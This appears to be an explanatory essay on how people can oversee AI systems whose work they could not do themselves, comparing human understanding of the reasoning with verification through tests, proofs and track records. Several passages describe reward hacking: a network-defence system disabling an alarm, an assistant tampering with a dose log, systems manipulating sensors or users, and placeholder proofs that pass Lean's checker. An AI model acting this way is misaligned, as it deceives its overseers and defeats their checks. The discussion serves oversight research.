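# Human understanding or verified results: how to oversee AI that outperforms people

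## What an overseer can check when an AI outperforms people

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people deliberately check an AI system and can accept, correct or stop its work. Most practical arrangements assume that the checker knows the job about as well as the system does, as when a senior radiologist reviews a machine's reading of a scan. This assumption fails when a system does work that none of its overseers could have done. Researchers call the resulting problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the question of whether an overseer with limited resources can still evaluate and steer a more capable system.

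### A dose calculator that nobody on the staff could have written

Suppose a hospital has a program that calculates drug doses from a patient's weight, age, kidney function and current medicines. It works through the coming day in small steps, and takes so long for patients on several drugs that the wards rarely wait for it. An AI system rewrites the program to answer at once, using mathematics that no pharmacist or programmer on the staff could have devised. The chief pharmacist has to decide whether the wards may use the new version.

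She could try to understand why the new code is right. With a programmer's help, she would work through the equations until she could explain why a child with failing kidneys gets less of a drug than a healthy one, and could predict what the program does when the kidney result is missing. By then she would probably also notice if the code confused micrograms with milligrams. But this may take months, and she may never manage it.

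Running the code on cases with known answers takes much less time. The hospital keeps, say, 20,000 past prescriptions that pharmacists confirmed, and a technician can compare the new program's answers with them in an afternoon. Full agreement is good evidence that the program works for patients who resemble those in the archive, but not for a premature baby on five medicines if the archive contains no such patient.

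A proof would cover that baby's case. The staff write down exactly what the program must do. For every permitted combination of inputs, its dose must stay under the published maximum and within one per cent of the dose from the old program, which is slow but which they understand. The AI system then supplies a mathematical proof that the new code meets these requirements, and a separate program checks the proof. If the check succeeds, the code meets the requirements for every permitted input, but the proof doesn't cover anything the staff forgot to write down.

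The hospital could also run the program alongside its pharmacists for six months and log every dose they overrule. The log will include problems that no archive contains, such as weights typed in pounds, but patients bear some of the risk during those months. Or the hospital could have another AI system look for faults. Suppose the second system reports that the program treats last month's kidney test as if it were today's. The pharmacist would be unlikely to find this herself in the program's thousands of lines, but she can confirm it in five minutes by testing an invented patient. A report of no faults is harder to use because she cannot tell whether the program has none or the search missed them.

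Engineers have already done something close to this with less dangerous software. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura, describes an experiment with zlib, a widely used program for compressing data. Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rewrote zlib in Lean, a language de Moura created for writing both programs and proofs. The new version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, at every compression level, for data under one gigabyte. In February, a faster version and a proof that it matches the plain one were still in progress. By June, slides from Lean (2026) showed the decompression theorem with a size limit that the user chooses.

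### What it means to exceed a reviewer

A system can raise these difficulties without outperforming people in general. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) measures capability task by task, against the people responsible for the work. By that measure, a system exceeds them when it produces what they could not produce, or could not verify line by line in the time they have. The hospital may be unable to check the dose calculator but able to check the same system's work on the staff rota. Speed alone can also cause these difficulties. If reviewers can read 100 changes a week and a system makes 400, they read only a quarter of them, however simple each change is.

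When the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean code, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In software, AI so far exceeds people mostly in volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An expert with enough time may well be able to understand such code.

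### Understanding a result and verifying it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a working definition of oversight from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that people undertake to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to a tolerable level. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to appoint people to the role and train them for it. A nurse who notices an odd dose by chance is not exercising oversight in this sense.

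*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, makes effective oversight depend on the overseer's causal power, self-control, fitting intentions and "epistemic access", which is the ability to know the relevant facts of the situation. A pharmacist with a thick file of passed tests has some epistemic access. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is enough or whether she needs to understand the code itself.

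Understanding a result means being able to say why it holds, predict what would change it and find an error in it. Understanding comes in degrees. One pharmacist may follow every line of the dose calculator. Another may know only the main idea, that the program estimates how fast the kidneys clear each drug and scales the dose to match. A third may know only what the inputs and outputs mean. Bodkin and colleagues include such degrees in a proposed oral examination for AI researchers, who would have to explain, without AI help, work that AI did for them. The researchers would need a deep understanding of a contribution's design and of how its implementation behaves, but only good familiarity with its findings. They would need to understand the resulting model's inner workings only as well as the field as a whole does, and the field's understanding is limited.

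Outcome verification means accepting work because its results pass a check, whether or not anyone follows how the system reached them. The comparison with old prescriptions, the proof and the six-month log are all checks of this kind. Each needs a standard of success, which is called a specification when it is stated explicitly. Specifications can be weak. The zlib theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, but a theorem of that form would also hold for a pair of programs that left every file unchanged and so compressed nothing. To make a strong specification easier to write, De Moura recommends using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one, which is how the hospital uses its old calculator. He also grants that a specification for a medical device involves values as well as logic. Somebody at the hospital has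 to decide how much untreated pain to accept in exchange for a lower risk of overdose, because the right balance can't be proved.

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program or theorem meets its formal specification, which is written in a language precise enough for a computer to process. The proof covers every input the specification names, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone chose to try. A track record is the observed history of a system's successes and failures in use. It requires only a way to recognise failures, so it is often the only evidence available for work too messy to specify formally.

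### How models reason and learn, and how Lean checks a proof

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. An overseer might hope to check the answer by reading this text. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that this works only if the text drives the answer and contains enough for an outsider to reach the same answer. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, a model that calculates drug doses might write out a calculation that had no influence on the dose, or it might rely on notes too sketchy for a pharmacist to work out the same dose.

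Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and developers commonly attach the reward to the outcome. In the procedure that DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. A fixed rule compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases, and added a reward for using the required format. The training algorithm then computed for each attempt

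A = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and adjusted the model so that attempts with a positive A became likelier and those with a negative A rarer. If four of the 16 answers are right and all have the correct format, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The whole attempt shares a single score, so a careless step inside a right answer gains as much as a sound one. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reasoning, which the reward left unconstrained apart from its format, came out hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. In training the successor model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, at the price of slightly worse performance.

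The alternative is process supervision, which judges the steps a system takes, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final result. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards for steps give denser feedback but are harder to collect, and easier to exploit if their designers specify them badly. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use trained models to judge either steps or results on reasoning tasks because it had seen such models lead to reward hacking, where a system scores well on a check in a way that defeats the check's purpose.

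A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Proof assistants such as Lean separate finding a proof from checking it. The proof can come from any source, including a mathematician, a brute-force search or an AI model. Lean translates it into a long expression in a small core language, and a short program called the kernel works out what the expression proves. The kernel accepts the proof only if this matches the theorem as stated. A reader can ignore bugs in the search, because a faulty proof will fail at the kernel. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* names this principle after the Dutch mathematician de Bruijn. De Moura says such a kernel is a few thousand lines long. Programmers have written independent versions in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on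 machines to check new results* explains.

The kernel does not check whether the theorem means what its reader thinks it means. Lean's reference manual treats this as a separate question, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones as potentially misleading. For high-risk cases, it recommends keeping the theorem's statement in a trusted file, so that a tool can compare it with what the submitted proof actually proves. The hospital would also have to trust the compiler. The proof covers the program as written in Lean, but the computer on the ward runs the compiler's translation, so a compiler error could make the dose wrong even though the proof is still valid.

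### Three decisions that oversight serves

Much confusion about oversight comes from treating decisions that need different evidence as if they were the same. The chief pharmacist is deciding whether to accept one piece of work. She decides once for each version, she can delay the decision, and a slow or expensive check may be worthwhile.

The company that trains the AI system has to decide which attempts to reward, and there are too many for anyone to read carefully. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run consisted of 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, so the automatic rule graded roughly five million attempts. Rewarding a bad attempt also makes the model more likely to produce others like it, whereas a pharmacist who misses a bad program lets through only that program.

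Overseers must also decide whether to keep trusting a system in use, including whether the calculator should still be running next month and whether the AI system may make its next change without anyone's approval. No single result can settle this. Gaube and colleagues distinguish layers of oversight that can help. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report works in real time. A designer who monitors performance over many patients, and retrains the system when it drifts, does what they call systemic oversight. A compliance officer who enforces legal and contractual duties adds another layer. The pharmacist might accept the program because of a proof and still want all these layers, since the drugs on the ward will change.

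### Where the positions part

On the understanding view, the people responsible for a piece of work must be able to explain it before it goes ahead. Bodkin and colleagues write that approval of AI-written output without comprehension "is meaningless".

On the verification view, people can accept work that nobody understands if its results pass a strong enough check. People then put their effort into deciding what the work should achieve. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends this division, with the verifier checking the answer and a human checking the question.

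Supporters of assisted checking want people to make the judgement with help from other AI systems, which would criticise the work, argue about it or break it into parts. They argue that, with a suitable procedure, an overseer can check the resulting claim even if they could never reproduce the work.

These views are closer than the slogans make them sound. Miranda wants people to understand the statement, definitions and assumptions of a proof, and Bodkin and colleagues don't require researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. They disagree about what people need to understand, and how much, and the answer depends largely on questions of fact.

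The verification view assumes that checking is easier than doing across a wide range of tasks, of which mathematics is the most favorable. It also assumes that people can write specifications that cover everything important, including unwanted side effects, and that a system cannot learn to pass the checks without doing the task properly. Relying on a track record further assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. The understanding view depends a good deal on whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, and on whether explanations improve people's judgment or only make them more confident. Assisted checking can also create false confidence, because an AI critic can be persuasive and wrong. The best-known form of assisted checking is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim before a human judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the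 evidence for debate as primarily theoretical, with little testing at scale.

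## The case for requiring people to understand the reasoning

Training gives an AI system a great deal of information about which actions succeed. The understanding view begins with the worry that the person who judges those actions may lack some of it. The computer scientist Paul Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight. An overseer solves it if she can find out all the information about how good a proposed action is that shapes what the system does.

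In one of Christiano's examples, someone trains a system to protect a computer network and rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened. Training then favours any action that leaves the owner believing the network is safe, so disabling the alarm earns the same reward as keeping attackers out. The owner could record every bit that crosses the network and still not detect this, because a harmful string of bits can look like any other. Christiano makes a similar point about art. A judge who rewards originality can't always tell by looking at a painting whether it copies an obscure work, so she may need to know which works the system drew on.

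The overseer could refuse to reward anything she doesn't understand. Christiano objects that she would lose a lot, because she would never allow actions that have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover. If she instead approves an action because similar ones turned out well, the system may still have information she lacks, such as why the earlier ones only looked good. An explanation from the system would help, but she also needs to hear why an action might be bad, and some of the patterns a system learns from its training data are too complicated to explain.

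Informed oversight requires the overseer to know the information the model has learned, but not how every part of the model works. A statistician who fits a straight line to data could not have guessed the slope beforehand, but afterwards she probably knows everything that can be learned from the fitted line. A large neural network has no such summary. Christiano doesn't expect an unaided person to manage without one, and hopes to give the overseer enough AI help to know what the model has learned.

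### When results arrive too late

Stuhlmüller and Byun turned this worry into a programme for building AI systems in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, an organisation that worked on AI for reviewing scientific literature. They place systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into steps that make sense on their own and supervise each step directly. At the other, developers train the whole system on its final results, and the parts take whatever form raises the score. For example, MuZero, a program that plays chess and Go, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But training adjusts all the components together to predict good moves, so this one need not represent the game in a way people can interpret.

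For some tasks, results come too late to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to see whether a forecast about a vaccine was right before rewarding the forecaster. Persuading someone in a short conversation, by contrast, gives a result within minutes. Ought feared that AI trained on outcomes would therefore become good at persuasion long before it became good at policy or long-range planning. The hospital's dose calculator has a similar problem. If it set doses slightly too high for a drug that damages the kidneys over ten years, the damage would not appear in a six-month log and would be permanent by the time anyone detected it.

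People trust some work before they see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the modules. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools by the age of the sediment around them. Ought also describes how someone might decide whether to take iron supplements. They would settle the exact question, find the relevant trials, discard those with a high risk of bias and combine the rest. They could check each step without waiting to see how the supplements affected their health.

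These examples depend on past outcomes more than Ought acknowledges. Engineers trusted the telescope's modules partly because they had tested them, and doctors prefer randomised trials partly because other methods have misled them. In a field where results never arrive, experts may all find a procedure sensible because they all make the same error. Still, if a task's results will come too late, people can only judge the work itself, using methods that have proved reliable elsewhere.

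Ought also argues that AI systems, like people, can game outcomes. Developers can't write down a goal such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward a substitute, such as favourable ratings. A sufficiently capable system will raise the ratings in whatever way is easiest, including by tampering with the sensors behind them. An AI business adviser trained on outcomes learns to recommend the hires and product launches that look good in hindsight, while a process-based adviser learns to recommend those that a well-informed supervisor would endorse in advance.

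### How people supervise steps

Process supervision puts part of this programme into practice, mostly in mathematics, where a model can write out its solution step by step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, was the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. It used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with whole-number answers.

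A model wrote several solutions to each problem. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept 9,856 labelled steps from 1,560 solutions.

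They then used these labels to train a second language model, called a process reward model, to predict after each step whether the solution was still correct. An outcome reward model has the same design but is trained on labels that are easier to produce, in which every step counts as correct if the final answer is right.

To answer a new question, the first model wrote 96 solutions, and the reward model gave each one a probability p of being correct. The researchers added up these probabilities for each final answer f:

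score(f) = sum of p over all solutions that end in f

The method chooses the answer with the highest score and, among the solutions that reached it, the one with the highest p. Suppose five solutions end in 18 with p = 0.3 each, and three end in 12 with p = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The method picks 12 because its p values add up to 1.9, compared with 1.5 for 18. A majority vote would have picked 18.

Uesato and colleagues counted wrong final answers and, separately, right answers that contained at least one faulty step. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and doubled this to get the right answer, 12.

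| Training of the model | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

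Rewarding final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitating human solutions, with far less labelling, but more of its right answers had faulty reasoning. The size of this difference is uncertain because annotators often disagreed about what was a mistake. The 12.4% in the third row would fall to 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators marked it, and rise to 22.8% if one was enough.

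Human step labels also mattered less than the understanding view might suggest. With an outcome reward model, the rate of faulty reasoning fell to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% with a process reward model. The outcome reward model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant gets a better satisfaction rating by manipulating its user.

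In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger experiment, which *LeanPRM* (2026) describes as scaling up process supervision for mathematics. They used harder problems from a collection called MATH and gathered 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Their best process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. Process supervision also clearly beat outcome supervision on final answers, which it had barely done on the school problems.

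Labelling on that scale was expensive, and researchers soon looked for ways to do without the annotators. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the most common one. A program takes a partial solution, has a model complete it many times, and scores the partial solution's last step by the share of completions that reach the known answer. If six of eight completions succeed, the step scores 0.75. Every step gets a label without anyone having to understand it, so the method is outcome supervision applied to individual steps. Other researchers take their step labels from the proof assistant Lean, which also replaces a person's judgement.

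DeepSeek-R1-Zero then reached high accuracy with rewards only for final answers and format. Developers no longer needed step labels to make a model accurate where a program could check the answer. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also cites findings that process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. A process reward model is itself a trained model, so, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, another model can learn to game it, and its judgements are hard to inspect.

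Researchers still work on the method, but *PRO-Step* (2026) finds that they have concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. For AI agents, which act as well as reason, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the quality of a single action usually has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. Ought most wanted an alternative to judging by outcomes for long-range tasks of this kind. The 2022 finding about faulty reasoning still matters to anyone who relies on the reasoning, such as a student learning from it, but accuracy alone is now a poor argument for supervising steps.

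### Approval before the consequences

Uesato and colleagues also argued that supervising steps can reduce an AI's incentive to tamper with the measure of its results, though their experiment could not test this. Suppose the hospital rewards an AI assistant at the end of each month if pharmacists have overruled few doses. On the first day, the assistant alters the logging program so that it misses some of the overruled doses. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces all the actions that led to the good monthly figure, including the tampering, so the assistant becomes more likely to tamper again. If the hospital instead had a pharmacist score each action when the assistant proposed it, and kept the monthly figure out of training, the assistant would gain nothing from the later effects of tampering.

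This approach has also gone by the name MONA since 2025, according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*. The letters stand for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In its simplest form, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action at time t on

r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

where each r is a reward that arrives at that time. The myopic version replaces the later rewards with a(t), the overseer's estimate, made now, of how useful the action will be in future:

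r(t) + a(t)

The overseer can consider long-term effects even though the optimisation is short-sighted. The pharmacist can approve a tedious improvement to the log that won't help until next year, because she can see why it will help then.

The system's foresight then depends on the overseer's. Christiano had argued that for effects decades away there is no real alternative to rewarding what the overseer expects, and he granted that this makes the system only as competent as her forecasts. The method also doesn't help if she fails to recognise tampering. If the change to the log looks like routine maintenance, she will approve it, and training will favour similar changes. But training no longer rewards a harmless-looking first step for what it makes possible later.

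### Institutions that have to answer for decisions

In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) bases the case for understanding on what institutions owe the public. When a model gives advice on military logistics or financial risk, Park argues, someone must be able to ask what the model optimised, which evidence it left out and whether it answered the right question. If nobody can follow the logic of a decision, the institution has no good way to correct, refuse or defend it.

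Park's main example comes from mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed the conjecture for eighty years. On the same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it into human mathematical language. Experts had to simplify and improve the argument before others could build on it. Park fears that the United States is losing the people who can do this. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Chicago announced a 30% cut in its doctoral intake. This training takes years, so a country can't recreate the expertise after something has gone wrong.

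This is a good argument for keeping people who could understand a machine's work. It doesn't show that one of them must understand every result before anyone uses it, and Park doesn't claim it does. His most concrete proposal is that AI systems should state the claims on which a serious decision depends in a form that a machine can check, so that auditors don't have to rely on the system's own account of why it is right. But Park thinks such checking needs human expertise too. When one team had an automated system translate the Erdős result into Lean, the system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing, and it takes someone who knows the mathematics to notice them.

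Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, applies this concern to individual approvals. Several coding agents ask a person to allow or deny a command when she cannot realistically work out in time what it will do. She can click "allow" all day without understanding the commands, and this will still count as oversight under a rule that requires only her approval. Lumbroso calls language "cybernetic" when its job is to get something done, and "epistemic" when it conveys an understanding that the listener can check. Both kinds have appropriate uses, but the danger is text that looks like an explanation and serves only to win approval.

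Suppose an agent reports that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. This may be true or just what its supervisor wants to hear. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a component that no longer exists, she can check that. The reason also implies that the agent should have kept the older version if the component had still existed. Lumbroso wants every consequential choice to come with such a condition. He would test the record by whether a second reader can use it to predict what the agent would do if circumstances changed. Understanding a decision includes being able to make that prediction, so an overseer who had merely clicked "allow" would fail the test.

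Lumbroso accepts less than full understanding. He calls a reason legible if an outsider can read it, contestable if it also states what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the agent does. He once had AI systems build a mobile application in a programming language he didn't need to read. He could verify that the application did what he wanted, but he could only read and challenge the systems' reasons for writing the code as they did. He offers this as an illustration and has no comparison case to show that the recorded reasons improved the work.

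Human institutions don't always meet even this standard. Lumbroso cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' discretionary decisions followed racial patterns among defendants with the same risk score. The rules did not require judges to record their reasons in a form others could assess, so nobody could reliably audit the grounds for an individual sentence. The pattern became visible only when economists later analysed the sentences in aggregate.

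An overseer can also know a lot about a system without following its reasoning in a particular case. Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and conclude in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who oversee AI agents need adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do. A biologist might know that an agent tends to delete files it considers redundant, and watch for this, without knowing why it chose a particular analysis. That may be enough for small, reversible tasks.

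### Whether people can follow work they could not have done

The weakest premise in the case is that people can understand superhuman work at all. Early experiments on process supervision don't test this premise. Uesato and colleagues' annotators judged school arithmetic with a reference solution beside them.

The Erdős result is better evidence. Nobody had found the argument in eighty years, but once it existed, experts could follow it, simplify it and explain it to others. Yet this was a single result on a famous question, and nine mathematicians signed the explanation. Few pieces of work will get that much attention. A software team that receives 400 changes a week can't have a panel of experts review each one.

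In some fields the reasons may be harder to grasp than the results. Uesato and colleagues mention chip design, where a system can improve a layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but people supervising each step would need expert knowledge of why each choice is good. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the more troubling possibility that AI systems doing AI safety research will propose solutions that rest on arguments people cannot evaluate. Training also removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers would then have less reason to trust a convincing argument from an AI system than one from a colleague.

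People who hold the understanding view can reply that these are reasons to limit the systems, and that people should not carry out a proposal no one can follow. Christiano illustrates the drawback of this rule with an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that no one can understand. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them.

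How much people give up by requiring an explanation they understand depends on the alternative. If the hospital refused the new dose calculator and kept the old one, the wards would lose some time. Refusal does far more harm if the proposal is a treatment for a disease that has no other treatment. It is also hard to keep refusing when a competitor accepts what works. Ought acknowledged in 2022 that training a whole system on a single measure can almost always improve that measure, though the system's parts stop making sense on their own. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and abandoned them for this gain in performance. Ought hoped that people would switch to process-based systems for the most dangerous uses once early AI systems had caused trouble, provided that someone had made process-based systems good enough by then. The success of reasoning models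 trained on outcomes has since made that harder, because process-based systems now have stronger rivals to match.

A limit would not remove every surprise either. Uesato and colleagues observe that decisions that look innocuous one at a time can have large effects together, so someone may understand each step and still misjudge the whole. They conclude that process-based methods can compete in general only if human understanding improves, through training, expert advice or help from other AI systems, including debate.

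## The case for relying on verified results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why it works. Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), an essay on scientific discoveries by AI, that scientists don't fully understand metformin either, though millions of people have taken it for diabetes over more than 70 years.

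People who would rely on verified results cite these drugs as a precedent. Nobody could explain at the time why the drugs worked, but withholding them until someone could explain it would have left patients in pain or in danger. Doctors needed evidence that the drugs did more good than harm, and they could get it by watching what happened to patients.

### Explanations that failed in trials

Doctors have also done harm by trusting a good explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group. About nine in ten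 drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, although developers usually start from a theory of the disease.

When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible mechanism. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a version of this argument that includes the claim that opaque decisions are already common in medicine. A doctor who lowers a dose for an elderly patient with two other illnesses may be unable to say exactly why, and an equally qualified colleague might choose differently.

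Critics often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was correct for the hospitals that supplied the data, because they usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a doctor who used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put those patients at risk. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

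A supporter of verification can reply that the network passed a test of predicting who dies under normal care, but nobody had tested whether it could identify who needs care most. Hospitals should therefore approve an AI system as regulators approve a drug, for named uses and after a trial that compares it with usual care, and should keep auditing it afterwards. This is a good rule, but another test on records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. Someone had to look at what the model had learned and know enough medicine to find it odd.

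The comparison with drugs has other weaknesses. According to a rebuttal in the same review, doctors can often expect a drug to work about as well outside its trial as it did inside, whereas a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* compares AI with radiography machines instead. Only specialists may operate these, because controlling the ways a machine can fail requires some knowledge of how it works. Carter adds that metformin came from a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials, and that discoveries by AI may have no such history. But the clinical trial matters most for deciding whether a drug works, and a drug designed by AI can go through one too.

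### When a reliable process justifies a belief

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives a philosophical basis for relying on verified results. It starts from computer simulations, which scientists relied on long before they had language models and which can run through far more steps than anyone could check. Durán and Formanek call such a process epistemically opaque to a person who lacks access to the steps that justify its result and could not survey them all. If justified belief required surveying those steps, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their simulation results.

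Durán and Formanek reject that requirement. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likelier that the next cup will be good, while a good cup that a bad machine made by luck does not. In computational reliabilism, the process is a computer simulation:

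If a person believes p because of the results of simulation m, and m is reliable, then her belief in p is justified.

Goldman doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter. They expect a researcher who trusts a procedure for checking a simulation to be able to defend that trust with reasons, though she doesn't have to follow the simulation itself. Those reasons rest on further methods, which need support of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

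Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. The first, verification and validation, is often decisive. Verification here has the narrow sense of checking that the program correctly solves the equations behind it, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and put more trust in a result that all of them produce. For example, one team compared an epidemic simulation that represented individual Italians with one that divided the population into cells on a map. The third is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

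Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and shows that it requires more than high accuracy. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Durán puts its accuracy at about 95%. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still argues that no one is justified in believing its classification of a person, because what counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either.

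He therefore groups the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, how well the system incorporates established scientific concepts and theories, and whether it survives debate, testing and replication by other people. This brings a lot of human understanding back into the theory, but it is understanding of the subject and the checks, which people can have without knowing how the algorithm reached a particular answer.

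The same indicators can also be grounds for distrust. Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from becoming a catastrophe. An inspector could have objected to all of this without tracing the bug that caused the overdoses.

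Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a bolder claim. He argues that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. For Shen, to trust a system is to trust it to fulfil a contract, which sets out the tasks, the range of cases and what counts as success. The system's trustworthiness is then

P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

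Evidence that a model is reliable may come from tests, or from a theorem about how models of its design behave. Interpretability isn't necessary for trust, because doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people who bet on chess choose players by their past results without following their thinking. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop. Interpretability isn't sufficient either, since a model everyone can understand may perform badly, and an explanation may be untrustworthy. Shen holds that people need only be able to run the model on whatever inputs they choose.

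Verified results are enough only if people can recognise a right answer. A hospital can run its new dose calculator on an invented premature baby and compare the dose with the old program's. For a drug that the old program doesn't cover, the pharmacist would have nothing to compare the new dose with. Shen accepts that people must then reason from indirect evidence, and that interpretability can help them because it may need less data and can be used even when nobody has fully specified what the system is supposed to do. His argument works best for narrow tools with plenty of known answers.

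### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The dose calculator's proof in the opening example covers only the numbers that the program prints, but whether a dose harms someone depends on what it does in the body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for producing guarantees that cover such effects. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. If the world behaves as modelled, a verifier's proof then guarantees that the system meets the specification, or at least puts an upper bound on the probability that it won't.

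Suppose an AI system writes the software for a pump that gives a patient a drug once an hour. The hospital's world model has one equation, for the concentration c of the drug in the patient's blood, in milligrams per litre:

c(in an hour) = (1 − k) × c(now) + d

The variable k is the share of the drug that the body clears in an hour, and d is how much the next dose raises the concentration, c. Patients clear the drug at different rates, so the staff assume only that k is at least 0.1. Their safety specification requires that c never exceed 20.

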